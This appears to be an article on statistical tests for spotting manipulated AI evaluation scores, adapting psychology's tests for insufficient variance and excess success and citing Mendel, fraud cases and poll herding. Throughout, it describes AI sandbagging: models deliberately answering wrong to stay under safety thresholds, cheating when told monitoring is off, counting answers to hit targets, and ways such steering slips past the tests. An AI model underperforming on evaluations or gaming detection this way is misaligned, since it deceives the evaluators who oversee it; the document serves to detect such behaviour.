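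The calculation assumes a large question pool and simple random sampling. If the tester draws 500 questions from a pool of only 1,000, successive tests overlap, and the spread of scores for the model that fails a fixed half of the pool drops to about 1.6 points. Fixed quotas of easy and hard questions also reduce the spread for honest models.

### Steering that drives scores apart

A model can just as easily produce positive covariances, for example by deciding at the start of a long conversation whether to underperform on the test and acting on that decision throughout. If it scores 100% in half of its runs and 50% in the other half, the standard deviation is 25 points, which is larger than any sensible baseline would predict.

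Models can reach different decisions from the same prompt. In one experiment in *Propensities Please*, researchers instructed DeepSeek V3.1 to maximise its score on coding tests that honest code could not fully pass, and told it that the system watching for cheating was down. The model accepted this notice in 48% of its responses and cheated in a third of those. It never cheated in responses that doubted the notice. Each response was a separate attempt, so such differences would largely average out over a long benchmark. But if a whole benchmark ran in one conversation, a single judgment could affect every answer.

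Sandbagging can also make scores unusually sensitive to wording. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave models several instructions to underperform on 250 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.6 stayed at about 97% when told to aim for a percentage or to imitate a weak model, but fell to 32% when told to answer as a beginner. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, fell only from 90.2% to 83.5% on the beginner instruction. A model that isn't sandbagging could also be sensitive to such a persona, so a score change between prompts is weaker evidence of sandbagging than a change between identical runs.

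Some models sandbag by favoring one answer position. In Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B mostly chose the same position when instructed to underperform. If a model always chooses the same position, its score depends only on how often the right answer is there, so the score is the same for every seed. Shuffling the options before each run would give the model a one-in-four chance on each question and, with 500 questions, raise the standard deviation of its score from zero to 1.9 points.

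### Choosing among finished runs

A developer can steer published scores without changing the model. Suppose the honest model, which averages 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, takes the test ten times, and the developer publishes the score closest to 50%. If the developer does this for every published score, the standard deviation of the published scores is only about 0.25 points, and most of them are within one question of 50%. Publishing the highest of ten scores also narrows the spread, but only to about 59% of its original size.

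The answers within each run are independent, but selecting runs with scores near the target creates negative covariance between answers in the published runs. A published run with unusually many successes on the first half of the test tends to have fewer on the second half, because the developer would otherwise have discarded it. The full set of runs would have ordinary variation, so the test works only on the published subset.

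Choosing among runs can move a score only as far as random variation between runs allows. A target five points from the model's average is about three standard deviations away, and fewer than one in a hundred sets of ten runs would contain a score that far away in the right direction. To move a score further, a developer has to change the model or the setup, for example by choosing another scaffold. This shifts the average, but a left-tail test on repeated runs would not detect it because the variation between runs stays normal for the new configuration.

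Such steering may be easier to spot across checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Developers often test several of them, and if the model is improving, its score should generally rise from one to the next. A score that stays just under a safety threshold while results on related benchmarks climb is suspicious, even if no single set of runs is. But the pattern can also have an innocent explanation, such as faulty questions that limit how high the score can go.

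The table gives the expected standard deviation for each process on a 500-question benchmark with a target of 50%. The first row shows the honest model for comparison.

| Process | New seeds, same questions | New prompt templates | Fresh questions for each run | Successive checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model scoring 50% | About 1.6 points | 1.6 plus the effect of the template | 2.24 points | Follows real changes in ability |
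| Running count in a shared context | Almost zero | Almost zero, if the model keeps counting | Almost zero | Flat, even as ability rises |
| Independent random errors | 2.24 points | 2.24, or more if the error rate changes | 2.24 points | 2.24, or more if the error rate changes |
| Failing a fixed half of the questions | Zero | Zero, if the rule survives rewording | 2.24 points | Zero until the rule changes, then a jump |
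| One decision per run: score 100% or 50%, equally likely | 25 points | About 25, or less if the wordings favour one decision | About 25 points | About 25, or less if one decision becomes likelier |
| Developer publishes the closest of ten runs | About 0.25 points | Small, if the developer also chooses among templates | About 0.35 points | Small, while the target is within reach of luck |
| Developer adjusts the model or setup, then tests normally | The new configuration's baseline | Baseline plus the effect of the template | 2.24 points | Flat, if the developer readjusts each time |

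Evaluations are usually repeated on the same questions with new seeds, but the results are then too close under some kinds of steering and too far apart under others. Using fresh questions distinguishes the causes better. If the variation is zero between seeds but rises to 2.24 points on fresh questions, the likely explanation is a fixed pattern of successes and failures, which may or may not be honest. If the variation stays near zero on fresh questions, something is controlling the total score.

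### How accurately models can hit a target

Van der Weij and colleagues ran the first experiments on getting models to aim for particular scores, which they released in 2024 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They also got models to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. Cacioli takes these results to mean that a model or its handlers can shape evaluation scores arbitrarily. Measurements on later models suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for models given only an instruction.

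In the MMLU experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, researchers asked 21 configurations of models from 2025 or earlier to hit eight target accuracies, evenly spaced between 0% and 100%, on 200 questions. The average miss ranged from 11.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 40.1 for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B normally scored 90%, and a model that scored 90% regardless of the target would miss by about 40 points on average, so QwQ-32B may have hardly responded to the targets.

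Even the best result is far from precise, since a model making random errors at exactly the right rate on 200 questions would miss its target by less than 3 points on average. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on how closely models hit their targets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed by an average of 12.3 points with reasoning and 27.4 without, while Qwen3-8B missed by 36.1 with reasoning and 30.1 without.

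More recently, Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer the same 250 questions at various percentages of their normal ability. Both models normally scored about 97%, so each intended score is slightly below the percentage requested.

| Requested share of normal ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
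| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested |

Neither model came close to any of its targets. Both scored almost as usual when asked for 60%, but their scores fell sharply when they were asked for 40%. GPT-5.6 also scored at its usual level when asked for 80% and, in the separate comparison of instructions, when asked for 40%.

Yang and Zhang's experiments on random choices suggest why. When they asked for a single "1" or "0" per request, all the models they tested gave mostly "0" if the requested probability of "1" was below 50% and mostly "1" if it was above. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced "1" in only 2% of responses when asked for 45%, and almost always when asked for more than 50%. Raising the temperature to its maximum made almost no difference.

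A model that treats a test question the same way will answer correctly whenever the target score is above 50% and incorrectly whenever it is below. Claude Opus 5's results look much like this, but GPT-5.6's result at 40% does not fit, and Gan and colleagues did not test the explanation. If the explanation is right, instructed models that see one question at a time will rarely make independent random errors like those in the worked example. They will tend to score near their ceiling or near zero, where scores can vary little.

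The difficulty seems to lie in generating randomness. Gu and colleagues told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server so rarely that an attacker targeting it would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model had followed the instruction. But leading models could convert a random number supplied in the prompt into a draw from the requested distribution, and an agent that can run code could generate its own random numbers. The switch-like behaviour is therefore a limitation of models without a source of random numbers, and a tester should not count on it when evaluating agents.

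Staying below a safety threshold is easier than hitting an exact score. In an example from *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models*, a model had to add 26 and 760. It wrote that the correct answer was 786, then chose 767 to avoid reaching a critical threshold. A model can deliberately answer every question wrong without keeping count, but its score will then be close to zero. To finish just below the threshold, where the result looks more natural, it has to keep count, use a suitable error rate or fail a fixed set of questions.

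Training can steer scores much more accurately than instructions can. Gan and colleagues trained an add-on for Qwen3.5-4B with an adjustable strength and calibrated it on half of their multiple-choice questions. On the other half, they aimed for scores of 71.1% and 53.3% and got 72.2% and 55.9%. The average miss was 1.9 points, which is less than one standard error on a test of that size. On questions about using software tools, the miss rose to 7 points even after separate calibration.

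The calibration also transferred poorly. With the setting meant to reduce performance to 60% of normal, the model overshot the intended score by 17.4 points on one public benchmark and 11.1 on another. Anyone steering scores this way would have to recalibrate for each benchmark, which is practical for a developer who knows the tests in advance. An evaluator with unpublished questions of a different kind might find that the scores differ by far more than chance would explain. Hitting the intended score also does not make the model's mistakes resemble those of a weaker model.

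When Gan and colleagues trained a model with rewards for scoring near a requested accuracy, none of the three versions they tried changed its score by more than 2 points. Their successful add-on changes the model's chances of answering correctly, and the model then answers each question as usual. Because the add-on doesn't hold the total in place as a running count would, the scores should have ordinary baseline variance, and a left-tail test on repeated runs should not flag them.

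These studies measure how far scores fall from their targets, which is different from how much the scores vary. An average miss of 12 points could come from a model that scores 62% every time it aims for 50%, or from one whose scores scatter widely on both sides of the target. Gan and colleagues trained each configuration only once and took the most likely answer to each multiple-choice question from their open models, so their results don't estimate the variation between seeds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* averages the misses over different targets. To measure what a left-tail test would detect, researchers would have to give a model the same target many times, both with each question in a fresh conversation and with all the questions in a shared one.

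## Tests for results that agree too closely

Evaluation scores can have less variance than the baseline if a model keeps a running count of its right answers, or if a developer publishes only the runs closest to a target. Psychologists have found the same pattern in their field, where published results agree more closely than expected by chance if researchers publish only the experiments that worked.

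### The test of insufficient variance

Schimmack (2014), in *The Test of Insufficient Variance (TIVA)*, turned this observation into a left-tail test for a set of studies. The tester first converts each study's p-value to a z-score. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the study's if there were no real effect, and the z-score is the number of standard errors between the result and zero. A two-sided p-value of .05 becomes a z-score of 1.96, and one of .01 becomes 2.58.

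The tester then calculates the variance of the z-scores. If researchers repeated one experiment many times with the same number of participants, the results would have a standard deviation of one standard error, by definition. Since z-scores are in units of standard errors, their variance would be 1. A stronger effect would raise all the z-scores together without changing how much they vary.

The last step is to multiply the observed variance by one less than the number of studies, k:

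χ² = (k − 1) × observed variance of the z-scores

If the studies are genuine repeats of each other, this quantity follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The area under the curve to the left of the observed value is the probability that genuine repeats would vary this little or less.

Schimmack's main example is a 2011 article in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported ten experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. Nine of the ten results were statistically significant. The variance of the z-scores was only 0.19, which gives a χ² of about 1.7 on 9 degrees of freedom. The p-value is .005, meaning that ten honestly reported studies would agree this closely about once in 200 times.

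Leaving out failures lowers the variance because it cuts off one side of the distribution. Suppose each study has a 50% chance of reaching significance, so its z-score is as likely to fall below 1.96 as above it. If researchers publish only the significant half, the variance of the published z-scores falls from 1 to 0.36. For ten studies, χ² would then average about 3.3, which is very close to the cutoff for a 5% test, so TIVA would detect the problem only about half the time even though every failure was left out.

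Bem's variance was lower still. Since all ten studies appeared in one article, Schimmack rules out journals' preference for positive results and blames questionable research practices. Schimmack's later article, *the replicability index is the most powerful tool to detect publication bias* (2020), gives an example from the original data. Bem had merged four small samples, none of which had a significant result, into one that did. Schimmack does not call this misconduct, because psychology's professional bodies did not treat such practices as misconduct.

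### Real differences can hide a shortfall

TIVA works best when all the studies have the same true z-score, but real studies differ in size and in the strength of the effect. Jerry Brunner, a statistician who commented on Schimmack's post, writes each z-score as M + e, where M is the study's true z-score and e is random error with a variance of 1. The variance of the z-scores is then 1 plus the variance of M.

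Honestly reported studies that differ from one another will therefore fail the test less than 5% of the time. Selectively reported studies can also pass, because differences between them can hide the missing variance. If M has a variance of 1 and selective reporting reduces the variance from luck to 0.25, the total is 1.25, which looks normal because it is above the minimum of 1. Brunner suggests sorting the studies into similar groups and adding up the χ² values, or using a regression to remove differences due to sample size.

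Renkewitz and Keiner (2019), in *How to Detect Publication Bias*, compared TIVA with five other methods on simulated sets of studies. *The Replication Crisis and Open Science in Psychology*, an editorial Renkewitz co-wrote, reports that some of the methods worked very well, even on small sets, if every non-significant result was missing and all the studies had the same true effect. Schimmack counts TIVA among the methods that worked well. All six methods did much worse when the true effects differed or some non-significant results were published.

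Schimmack also found TIVA weak in his own 2020 simulations. The test gained little power as the number of studies rose from 5 to 30, and it was useful only when researchers had suppressed every failure.

False alarms are less of a problem. Renkewitz and Keiner found that TIVA rarely exceeded its nominal error rate, according to Bartoš (2024) in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*. Bartoš applied TIVA to 61 articles about dishonest behaviour and flagged 11, when chance alone should produce about three at most. Preregistered studies, for which researchers publish their plans before collecting data, can also fail the test. *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected* reports a TIVA p-value of .002 for seven preregistered experiments in one article.

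TIVA would be unlikely to detect suspiciously low variance if applied directly to a developer's claimed wins over a rival on different benchmarks. In the invented example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 3-point lead would have a true z-score of about 0.7 on HumanEval and 3 on the much longer MATH. Differences that large between the true z-scores would hide any shortfall in chance variation.

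Repeated runs of one model on one benchmark with one prompt suit the test much better. They are exact replications, which psychologists can rarely arrange, and every run has the same true score. The tester can also calculate the expected variance from the model's answers to individual questions.

### Groups that match each other

TIVA needs a set of significance tests. In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) instead used the means and standard deviations that psychologists report for each group of participants, and described two cases as fraud based on them.

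The first involved the psychologist Dirk Smeesters. In a 2011 experiment, 169 people in 12 groups took a 20-question general knowledge test after receiving instructions in a coloured folder. The theory predicted that six groups would do well and six badly. The six low groups averaged between 9.07 and 9.78 right answers, and the six high groups between 11.43 and 12.07. With about 14 people in each group, each mean had a standard error of about three-quarters of a question. The means within each set of six had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a question, or 31% of the standard error.

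To find out how often luck would produce such close agreement, Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times. Each simulation drew random scores for every group from a bell curve with that group's reported standard deviation. The six low groups shared one true mean, and the six high groups shared another. Only 21 simulations produced means as similar as those in the article. Equal true means are the most generous assumption, since any real difference within either set of six would push the groups' averages further apart.

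The left-tail chi-square test gives much the same answer. The squared deviations within each set, divided by the squared standard error, add up to about 0.95 on 10 degrees of freedom, which has a probability of about 14 in 100,000. Simulation has the advantage that it does not have to assume a normal distribution. When Simonsohn obtained the raw data and drew the artificial groups from the actual scores, the probability was still between 18 and 30 in 100,000.

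In the other case, involving Lawrence Sanna, the standard deviations were too similar. Participants in one experiment poured hot sauce for a stranger. The averages for the three groups ranged from about 40 to 86 grams, but the standard deviations were 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65 grams. With 15 people in each group, the standard error of a standard deviation is about 4.6 grams, but the three reported values had a standard deviation of only about half a gram. Standard deviations at least this similar appeared in 1.3% of simulations, which is weak evidence for such a serious charge. Combining three experiments from the same article reduced the probability to 15 in 100,000.

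Sanna's version of the test is of little use on benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, because the average score determines the standard deviation of the marks. It could apply to benchmarks that score each task on a scale, if a developer published both the average and the standard deviation for several models or subjects.

A third case shows that a pattern across groups can be suspicious even when no single group is. In *Fake-Data Colada*, Nelson and Simonsohn (2014) examined an article by Jens Förster with 12 studies, each comparing a low, a control and a high group. If the true effect is linear, the control group's average should lie near the midpoint of the other two averages, but in small samples it should still differ noticeably from that midpoint. Across the 12 studies, the average difference was only 2.3% of the distance between the low and high groups. None of 100,000 simulations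 came that close, even though the simulated effect was perfectly linear. The statisticians who first raised concerns had estimated the odds of such linear results at less than one in 179 million.

Förster denied wrongdoing, though a university committee concluded that misconduct had occurred. *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?* reproduces the finding that the excessive linearity disappeared when investigators analysed men and women separately. The results for each sex varied in an ordinary way, but the deviations cancelled out when the two were combined. This pattern resembles a running count, since nothing makes honest samples of men and women, or separate conversations with a model, offset each other.

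### Mendel's peas

The oldest famous example is Gregor Mendel's genetics data from the 1860s. Mendel crossed pea plants and counted how many offspring had a given trait. His theory predicted exact proportions, such as a quarter or a third, and his counts came very close to them. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher calculated that honest counts would match the predictions at least that closely only about 7 times in 100,000. He concluded that most of the data "have been falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations".

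By probability alone, then, Mendel's data are even more suspicious than the averages in Smeesters's article. In *Fake Data* (2014), Simonsohn argues that they are still weaker evidence of fabrication, because Mendel knew what results his theory predicted. If an experiment gave 27% where the theory predicted 33%, he might have discarded a few doubtful plants or repeated the cross, but he would have had no reason to recheck counts that already matched the theory.

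Even mild selection of this kind can have a large effect. If someone does every experiment twice and reports the result closer to the prediction, the average squared distance from the prediction falls to 36% of what it would be without selection. *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (Pires and Branco, 2011) presents a model that fits both Mendel's data and Fisher's analysis without assuming deliberate fraud. According to the summary in *Statistical Inference* (2016), they propose that Mendel may have performed several experiments and reported only those that best fit the theory.

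No such explanation works for Smeesters. The theory predicted that the low groups would score below the high groups, but it gave no reason for the low groups to match each other. Dropping inconvenient participants to widen the gap would have made the matching groups less alike, relative to their standard errors. Smeesters gave the investigating committee an explanation of this kind, and Simonsohn points out that it predicts the opposite of the pattern in the data. Suppressing whole studies that failed can make the remaining averages slightly more similar, but not enough to raise suspicion.

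The same reasoning applies to AI scores. If a developer's scores cluster just below a safety threshold, the developer may have chosen which honest runs to report, or someone may have steered the model itself. If ten scores cluster at 63.4% and nobody had a reason to want that score, a fixed seed, copied results, invented numbers or a mistaken baseline would be a more likely explanation than selection toward a target.

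### Two tests for AI scores

These two patterns call for different tests. Suppose a model takes a benchmark K times and gets scores s₁ to s_K, with a mean of s̄. Let V be the baseline variance of a single run, and let t be a target. The first test measures the spread around the runs' own mean:

own-mean statistic = [(s₁ − s̄)² + (s₂ − s̄)² + … + (s_K − s̄)²] / V, with K − 1 degrees of freedom

The second measures the spread around the target:

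target statistic = [(s₁ − t)² + (s₂ − t)² + … + (s_K − t)²] / V, with K degrees of freedom

In both tests, the p-value is the probability that a chi-square variable with the given degrees of freedom is no larger than the statistic. The own-mean test is TIVA with V in place of 1. The target test follows the logic of Fisher's analysis of Mendel. It has one more degree of freedom than the own-mean test because the tester does not estimate the centre from the scores.

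For example, an honest model scoring about 50% on a 500-question benchmark might have a baseline standard deviation of 1.6 points. If five runs give 49.6%, 49.8%, 50.0%, 50.2% and 50.4%, the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.40, and dividing by 1.6² gives a statistic of 0.156. With 4 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.3%. If the tester had named 50% as the target beforehand, the statistic would be the same but have 5 degrees of freedom, giving a p-value of about 0.05%.

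Now suppose all five scores are 2 points lower. The own-mean test still gives 0.3%, but the target statistic rises to about 8, which is ordinary. A developer who aims a safe distance below a threshold can therefore pass a target test set at the threshold. The own-mean test still works because it doesn't require guessing the developer's target score.

Unlike the own-mean test, the target test can use a single score from each of several benchmarks. Each score gets its own target and baseline variance, and the tester adds up the results. If a developer's eight published scores each fell a fifth of a standard error from a rival's corresponding scores, the total would be 0.32 on 8 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 1 in 40,000. Honestly reported scores will usually be higher than the rival's on some benchmarks and lower on others, which raises the total and makes a false alarm less likely.

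The tester has to choose the target before seeing the scores, because almost any result will be close to some threshold, round number, rival's score or score from the developer's previous model. Christian Hennig, a statistician commenting on *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?*, objected to the Förster analysis because people calculated the probability of such straight lines only after noticing that the lines looked straight, and they might have noticed a different pattern instead. He still found the data fishy but thought the precise odds meant little.

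For reruns on the same questions, V must be the baseline variance, not the naive binomial variance. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 ten times, and the naive formula gives a p-value of 1.5% for those runs. With the baseline implied by the pass rates in the same study, the own-mean test gives a p-value between 42% and 66%, which is consistent with honest scores.

The chi-square calculation can also fail when only a few tasks are uncertain. In the desktop experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra always passed or always failed 48 of the 50 tasks. If it has an 80% chance of completing each of the other two, five runs will all produce the same total about 11% of the time, but the chi-square formula would give those identical totals a p-value of zero.

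Simonsohn's simulation method solves this problem. For each question, a computer draws a right or wrong answer according to the model's estimated chance of success, then adds up the answers to get a score. It does this K times, calculates the variance of the K scores, and repeats the whole process 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a variance no larger than the observed variance. For the desktop agent, no set of five scores could be significant at the 5% level, and reaching that level would take seven identical scores.

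### How many runs the tests need

Steering seldom removes all the variation, so the chance of detecting it depends on the number of runs. Suppose steering halves the standard deviation, which reduces the variance to a quarter. With five runs, the own-mean test at the 5% level flags a set of results if its statistic is below 0.711. Under steering, the statistic is a quarter of a chi-square variable with 4 degrees of freedom, so the test flags the results when that variable is below 2.84, which happens about 42% of the time. With ten runs, there are 9 degrees of freedom and the cutoff is 3.33. The chi-square variable then has to be below 13.3, so the test detects the steering about 85% of the time.

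| Number of runs | Standard deviation cut by a quarter | Cut by half | Cut by three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 19% | 56% |
| 5 | 13% | 42% | 98% |
| 10 | 25% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 48% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

These figures assume that V is known exactly and that scores follow a bell curve. Detection is somewhat more likely if the steered scores centre on the named target. The target test then detects a halved standard deviation 53% of the time with five runs and 89% of the time with ten.

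Published evaluations often use three runs, which are enough to detect interference only if it controls the score almost completely. If the interference cuts the standard deviation to a tenth of its honest value, a test on three runs detects it 99% of the time. If the interference is subtler, failing to find a shortfall in variance across three scores is little evidence against it.

Changing the prompt between runs reduces these chances in the same way that real differences between studies weaken TIVA. Messing shows by simulation that a longer benchmark does not shrink the added variation. Suppose the baseline standard deviation is 1.6 points, and changing the prompt for each run adds variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance without interference is then 2.6 + 9 = 11.6. If a developer's interference halves the chance part of the standard deviation but leaves the effect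 of the prompts alone, the total variance falls only to about 9.6. A test that used 2.6 for V could not detect this. Even with the correct V, the standard deviation would be only 9% lower than expected. Keeping the prompt fixed avoids this problem.

### Pollsters who follow the consensus

Election pollsters can draw their results toward a common value even if none of them invents data. A pollster whose result differs sharply from everyone else's risks embarrassment, so it may adjust the weights it gives to different groups of voters until the result looks more plausible, or decide not to publish. Analysts call this herding. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a British Polling Council investigation found signs that firms had herded in their last polls before the 2015 general election. The Council recommended that pollsters disclose the adjustments they make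 between the raw and published figures.

*Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) models herding in steps. A pollster draws a sample, sees an honest result, works out the consensus of other polls and compares the two. If each pollster published a figure halfway between its own result and a fixed consensus, the standard deviation across pollsters would halve, a reduction that can be detected 85% of the time with ten scores. The model's main evidence of herding is the spread of national polls over the last ten days of the campaign.

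A poll of 1,000 people in a close race has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but honest polls should vary by more than that. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) explains that pollsters use different methods and question wordings, so each measures preferences slightly differently. Polls that vary by exactly the sampling error may therefore be too uniform. As with TIVA, a test that uses only the sampling error will miss some herding.

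*Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections* (2024) gives an example of a small shortfall in variance. Over the last 20 days of a campaign, the polls had a standard deviation of 1.40 points, slightly below the sampling error for 1,000 voters. The variance is about 78% of what sampling alone would produce. A gap of that size would need roughly 100 independent polls to be significant at the 5% level, and slightly larger samples could explain it.

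Polls can also share an error without clustering tightly enough for a left-tail test to detect herding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* examines 11 exit polls from India's 2024 election. Their estimates for the governing alliance shared an error of 73 seats, but their spread was 22 seats, well above the roughly 8 implied by the pollsters' stated ranges. Similarly, benchmark answers leaked into training data could inflate every leading model's scores while leaving the spread between runs normal.

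Herding suggests how AI scores could agree too closely without anyone intending to deceive. An independent tester who scores 5 points below the developer's published figure has good reason to look for a fault in the setup, such as a hosting service that cuts off answers, but a tester who matches the figure has less reason to look. If testers search for errors only when they disagree with the developer, their published scores will cluster around the developer's. The own-mean test could detect this clustering among several independent testers, while the target test could use the developer's score, which is public before the others begin.

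### Close agreement in AI research

No published study appears to have run a left-tail test of this kind on AI evaluation scores. Researchers who measure variation between runs generally want to show that it is small, and treat close agreement as a sign that the benchmark is reliable.

*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, is typical. It evaluated eight models on 20 randomly generated versions of the questions, found no significant differences in scores between versions, and concluded that the results were highly reproducible. This test can detect too much variation but not too little. A researcher could have used the same data to check whether each model's 20 scores varied as much as expected when the questions change.

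*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) generated 32 versions of a test from the same set of scientific articles and gave them to Llama3-8B. The standard deviation of the scores was below 1 point, which the paper cites as evidence of stability. Whether that is low depends on the number of questions in each version. For a model scoring 50% on independently drawn questions, the expected standard deviation is 1 point with 2,500 questions and about 3.5 points with 200. Drawing every version from the same articles would also reduce the variation without any manipulation.

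*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) is the closest related proposal, though it is theoretical. It constructs a statistical test to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence using only a sequence of scores. The test relies on a model of an agent whose testing stops if its measured danger level reaches a safety threshold, so its evidence comes from how the scores change over time. Like a left-tail test, it doesn't require access to the agent's internal workings.

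Some published data already allow a first check. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one setup on LiveMCPBench, a test of 95 tasks in which agents use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The naive formula gives a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the own-mean statistic is about 29 on 22 degrees of freedom. Honest scores would vary this little or less about 85% of the time, so there is no sign of unusually low variance.

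A tester can draw that conclusion without knowing the chance of success on each task. Because the naive variance is never smaller than the baseline for independent tasks, scores that pass the test with the naive variance would also pass with the correct V. The tester needs the answers to individual questions only for scores that fail.

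## Tests for too many successes

TIVA is of little use when a developer reports wins over a rival on different benchmarks, but the number of wins can still be suspiciously high, because even a better model should lose some comparisons by chance.

### Adding up the expected successes

The excess-significance test comes from medicine. Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, compared the number of significant results in a set of studies with the number expected from the studies' power. A study's power is its chance of finding a significant result if the effect has a given size. It is near 100% for a large study of a strong effect but may be 20% for a small study of a weak one.

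The tester estimates the size of the effect, often by pooling all the studies, and works out each study's power. The sum of the powers is the expected number of significant results, E. If M studies report O significant results between them,

χ² = (O − E)²/E + (O − E)²/(M − E), with 1 degree of freedom

With only a few studies, the tester instead calculates the exact probability of getting O or more successes. A surplus could come from unpublished failures, selective analysis or invented data, and the test does not show which. Ioannidis and Trikalinos found a clear or possible surplus in six of eight large collections of clinical trials. An earlier conference abstract, *Significance-chasing bias*, warns that most research questions have too few studies for the test to detect much.

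The psychologist Gregory Francis applied the test to single articles in which every experiment had worked. The exact probability of that outcome is the product of the experiments' powers. Francis (2013), in *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias*, gives the example of four studies that seemed to show that clockwise movement makes people more open to novelty. Their powers were about 0.53, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.50, and the product is 0.078. So even if the effects were exactly as large as reported, all four studies would succeed only about 8% of the time. That is below the usual cutoff of 10%, which Francis calls somewhat arbitrary.

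Such results are common in psychology. Francis, Tanzman and Matthews (2014), in *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science*, examined 18 articles with four or more studies each and flagged 15.

### Eight wins out of eight

Suppose a developer's model is truly 5 points better than a rival's on each of eight benchmarks of 500 questions each. If both models' scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs, the measured lead has a standard deviation of √(1.6² + 1.6²), or 2.26 points. The developer claims a win only if the lead is significant at the 5% level, which requires a measured lead of at least 1.96 × 2.26, or 4.4 points. With a true lead of 5 points, the measured lead reaches that threshold about 60% of the time.

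The expected number of wins is therefore 8 × 0.6, or 4.8, and the chance of winning all eight is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. The chi-square formula gives a similar answer, with a statistic of 5.33 and a p-value of 2.1%. Seven or more wins would happen about 11% of the time, so at the 10% cutoff only eight wins would be suspicious.

The chance of winning all eight benchmarks depends heavily on the power of each comparison. It is 10% at 75% power and 66% at 95% power. A model far ahead of its rival should win all eight.

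Multiplying the powers also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Suppose the eight wins are over eight rivals on a single benchmark. All eight comparisons then use the same score for the developer's model, so one lucky run increases all eight leads. If every model's score has the same variance, any two leads have a correlation of 0.5. Each win still has a 60% chance, but the chance of eight wins rises from 1.7% to about 18%.

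Wins on different benchmarks can also be correlated, because the benchmarks may share questions or because a lucky training seed may have produced a model that does well on all of them. The seed causes this problem only if the tester calculates the powers from how models trained this way do on average. If the tester instead knows one finished model's true lead over the other on each benchmark, and the models answer each question in a fresh conversation, the only remaining randomness is in their answers, and it is independent across benchmarks.

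### Power estimated from the same results

Testers rarely know the true lead, so they tend to calculate power from the reported one. The resulting estimate is very unreliable for a single comparison. In the example above, a measured lead one standard deviation too low gives an estimated power of 23%, and one too high by the same amount gives 89%. Francis notes that when a study's true power is 50%, the power estimated from its result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%.

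These estimates are also biased towards 50%, so studies with high power look less powerful than they are. In Francis's simulations, this caused too many false alarms in large sets of honest studies with strong effects. Small sets produced too few false alarms. When he simulated 10,000 honest versions of the clockwise experiments, the test flagged only 17.

Hiding failures distorts the estimates much more. Francis simulated 1,000 sets of ten experiments, each with about 50% power, then removed the failed ones. A tester who knew the true effect would have flagged 84% of the censored sets, compared with 5.5% of the complete ones. A tester who estimated the effect from the published experiments would have flagged only 8.5% of the censored sets and 0.5% of the complete ones. Removing the failures exaggerates the effect, which makes the remaining successes look likely. In the few censored sets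 the test did flag, the effects were tightly clustered and not much larger than needed for significance, which is the pattern TIVA is designed to detect.

Pooling can also cause the opposite error. According to the blog Replication Index, the test may falsely suggest bias if it underestimates the studies' average power, and pooling works well only when the true effects are similar. Power should therefore be calculated separately for a 5-point lead on one benchmark and a 1-point lead on another.

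Benchmark testers can repeat the comparison by running both models again, an option psychologists usually lack. Ten new runs of each model would reduce the standard deviation of the measured lead from 2.26 points to about 0.7, and the developer's choice of results would not affect the new runs. The tester would need the same model versions and test setup.

### A selection that everyone already assumes

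Etz, in *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?*, argues that the test is unnecessary because almost any scientist would already agree that their field publishes too few failures. A flag only confirms this, and every set of studies that passes is a missed case. Etz also summarises an argument by the psychologist Richard Morey that bias is a property of the process, not of any one result. People who try to invent random strings of 0s and 1s switch between them too often. Their process is biased even when it produces a string such as 011101000, which has exactly the expected number of switches.

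Francis replied in the comments that knowing a field is biased does not tell readers whether a particular article is. In one of his cases, the researchers objected that he had raised a false alarm, but they also disclosed a sixth experiment that had narrowly missed significance. Adding it to the five published experiments raised the joint probability to 0.2, above the cutoff, so the full set passed the test. The disclosure also confirmed that the published set was selective.

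The reply also applies to AI. Most readers assume that developers choose flattering comparisons, but they cannot tell which results tables depend on that choice. The test also does not measure how much the selection matters, and this criticism is harder to answer. Francis discusses an example adapted from Simonsohn, in which 100 studies each have 97% power and all succeed. The probability that all 100 succeed is about 5%, so the test flags them, although full reporting would probably have added only about three failures.

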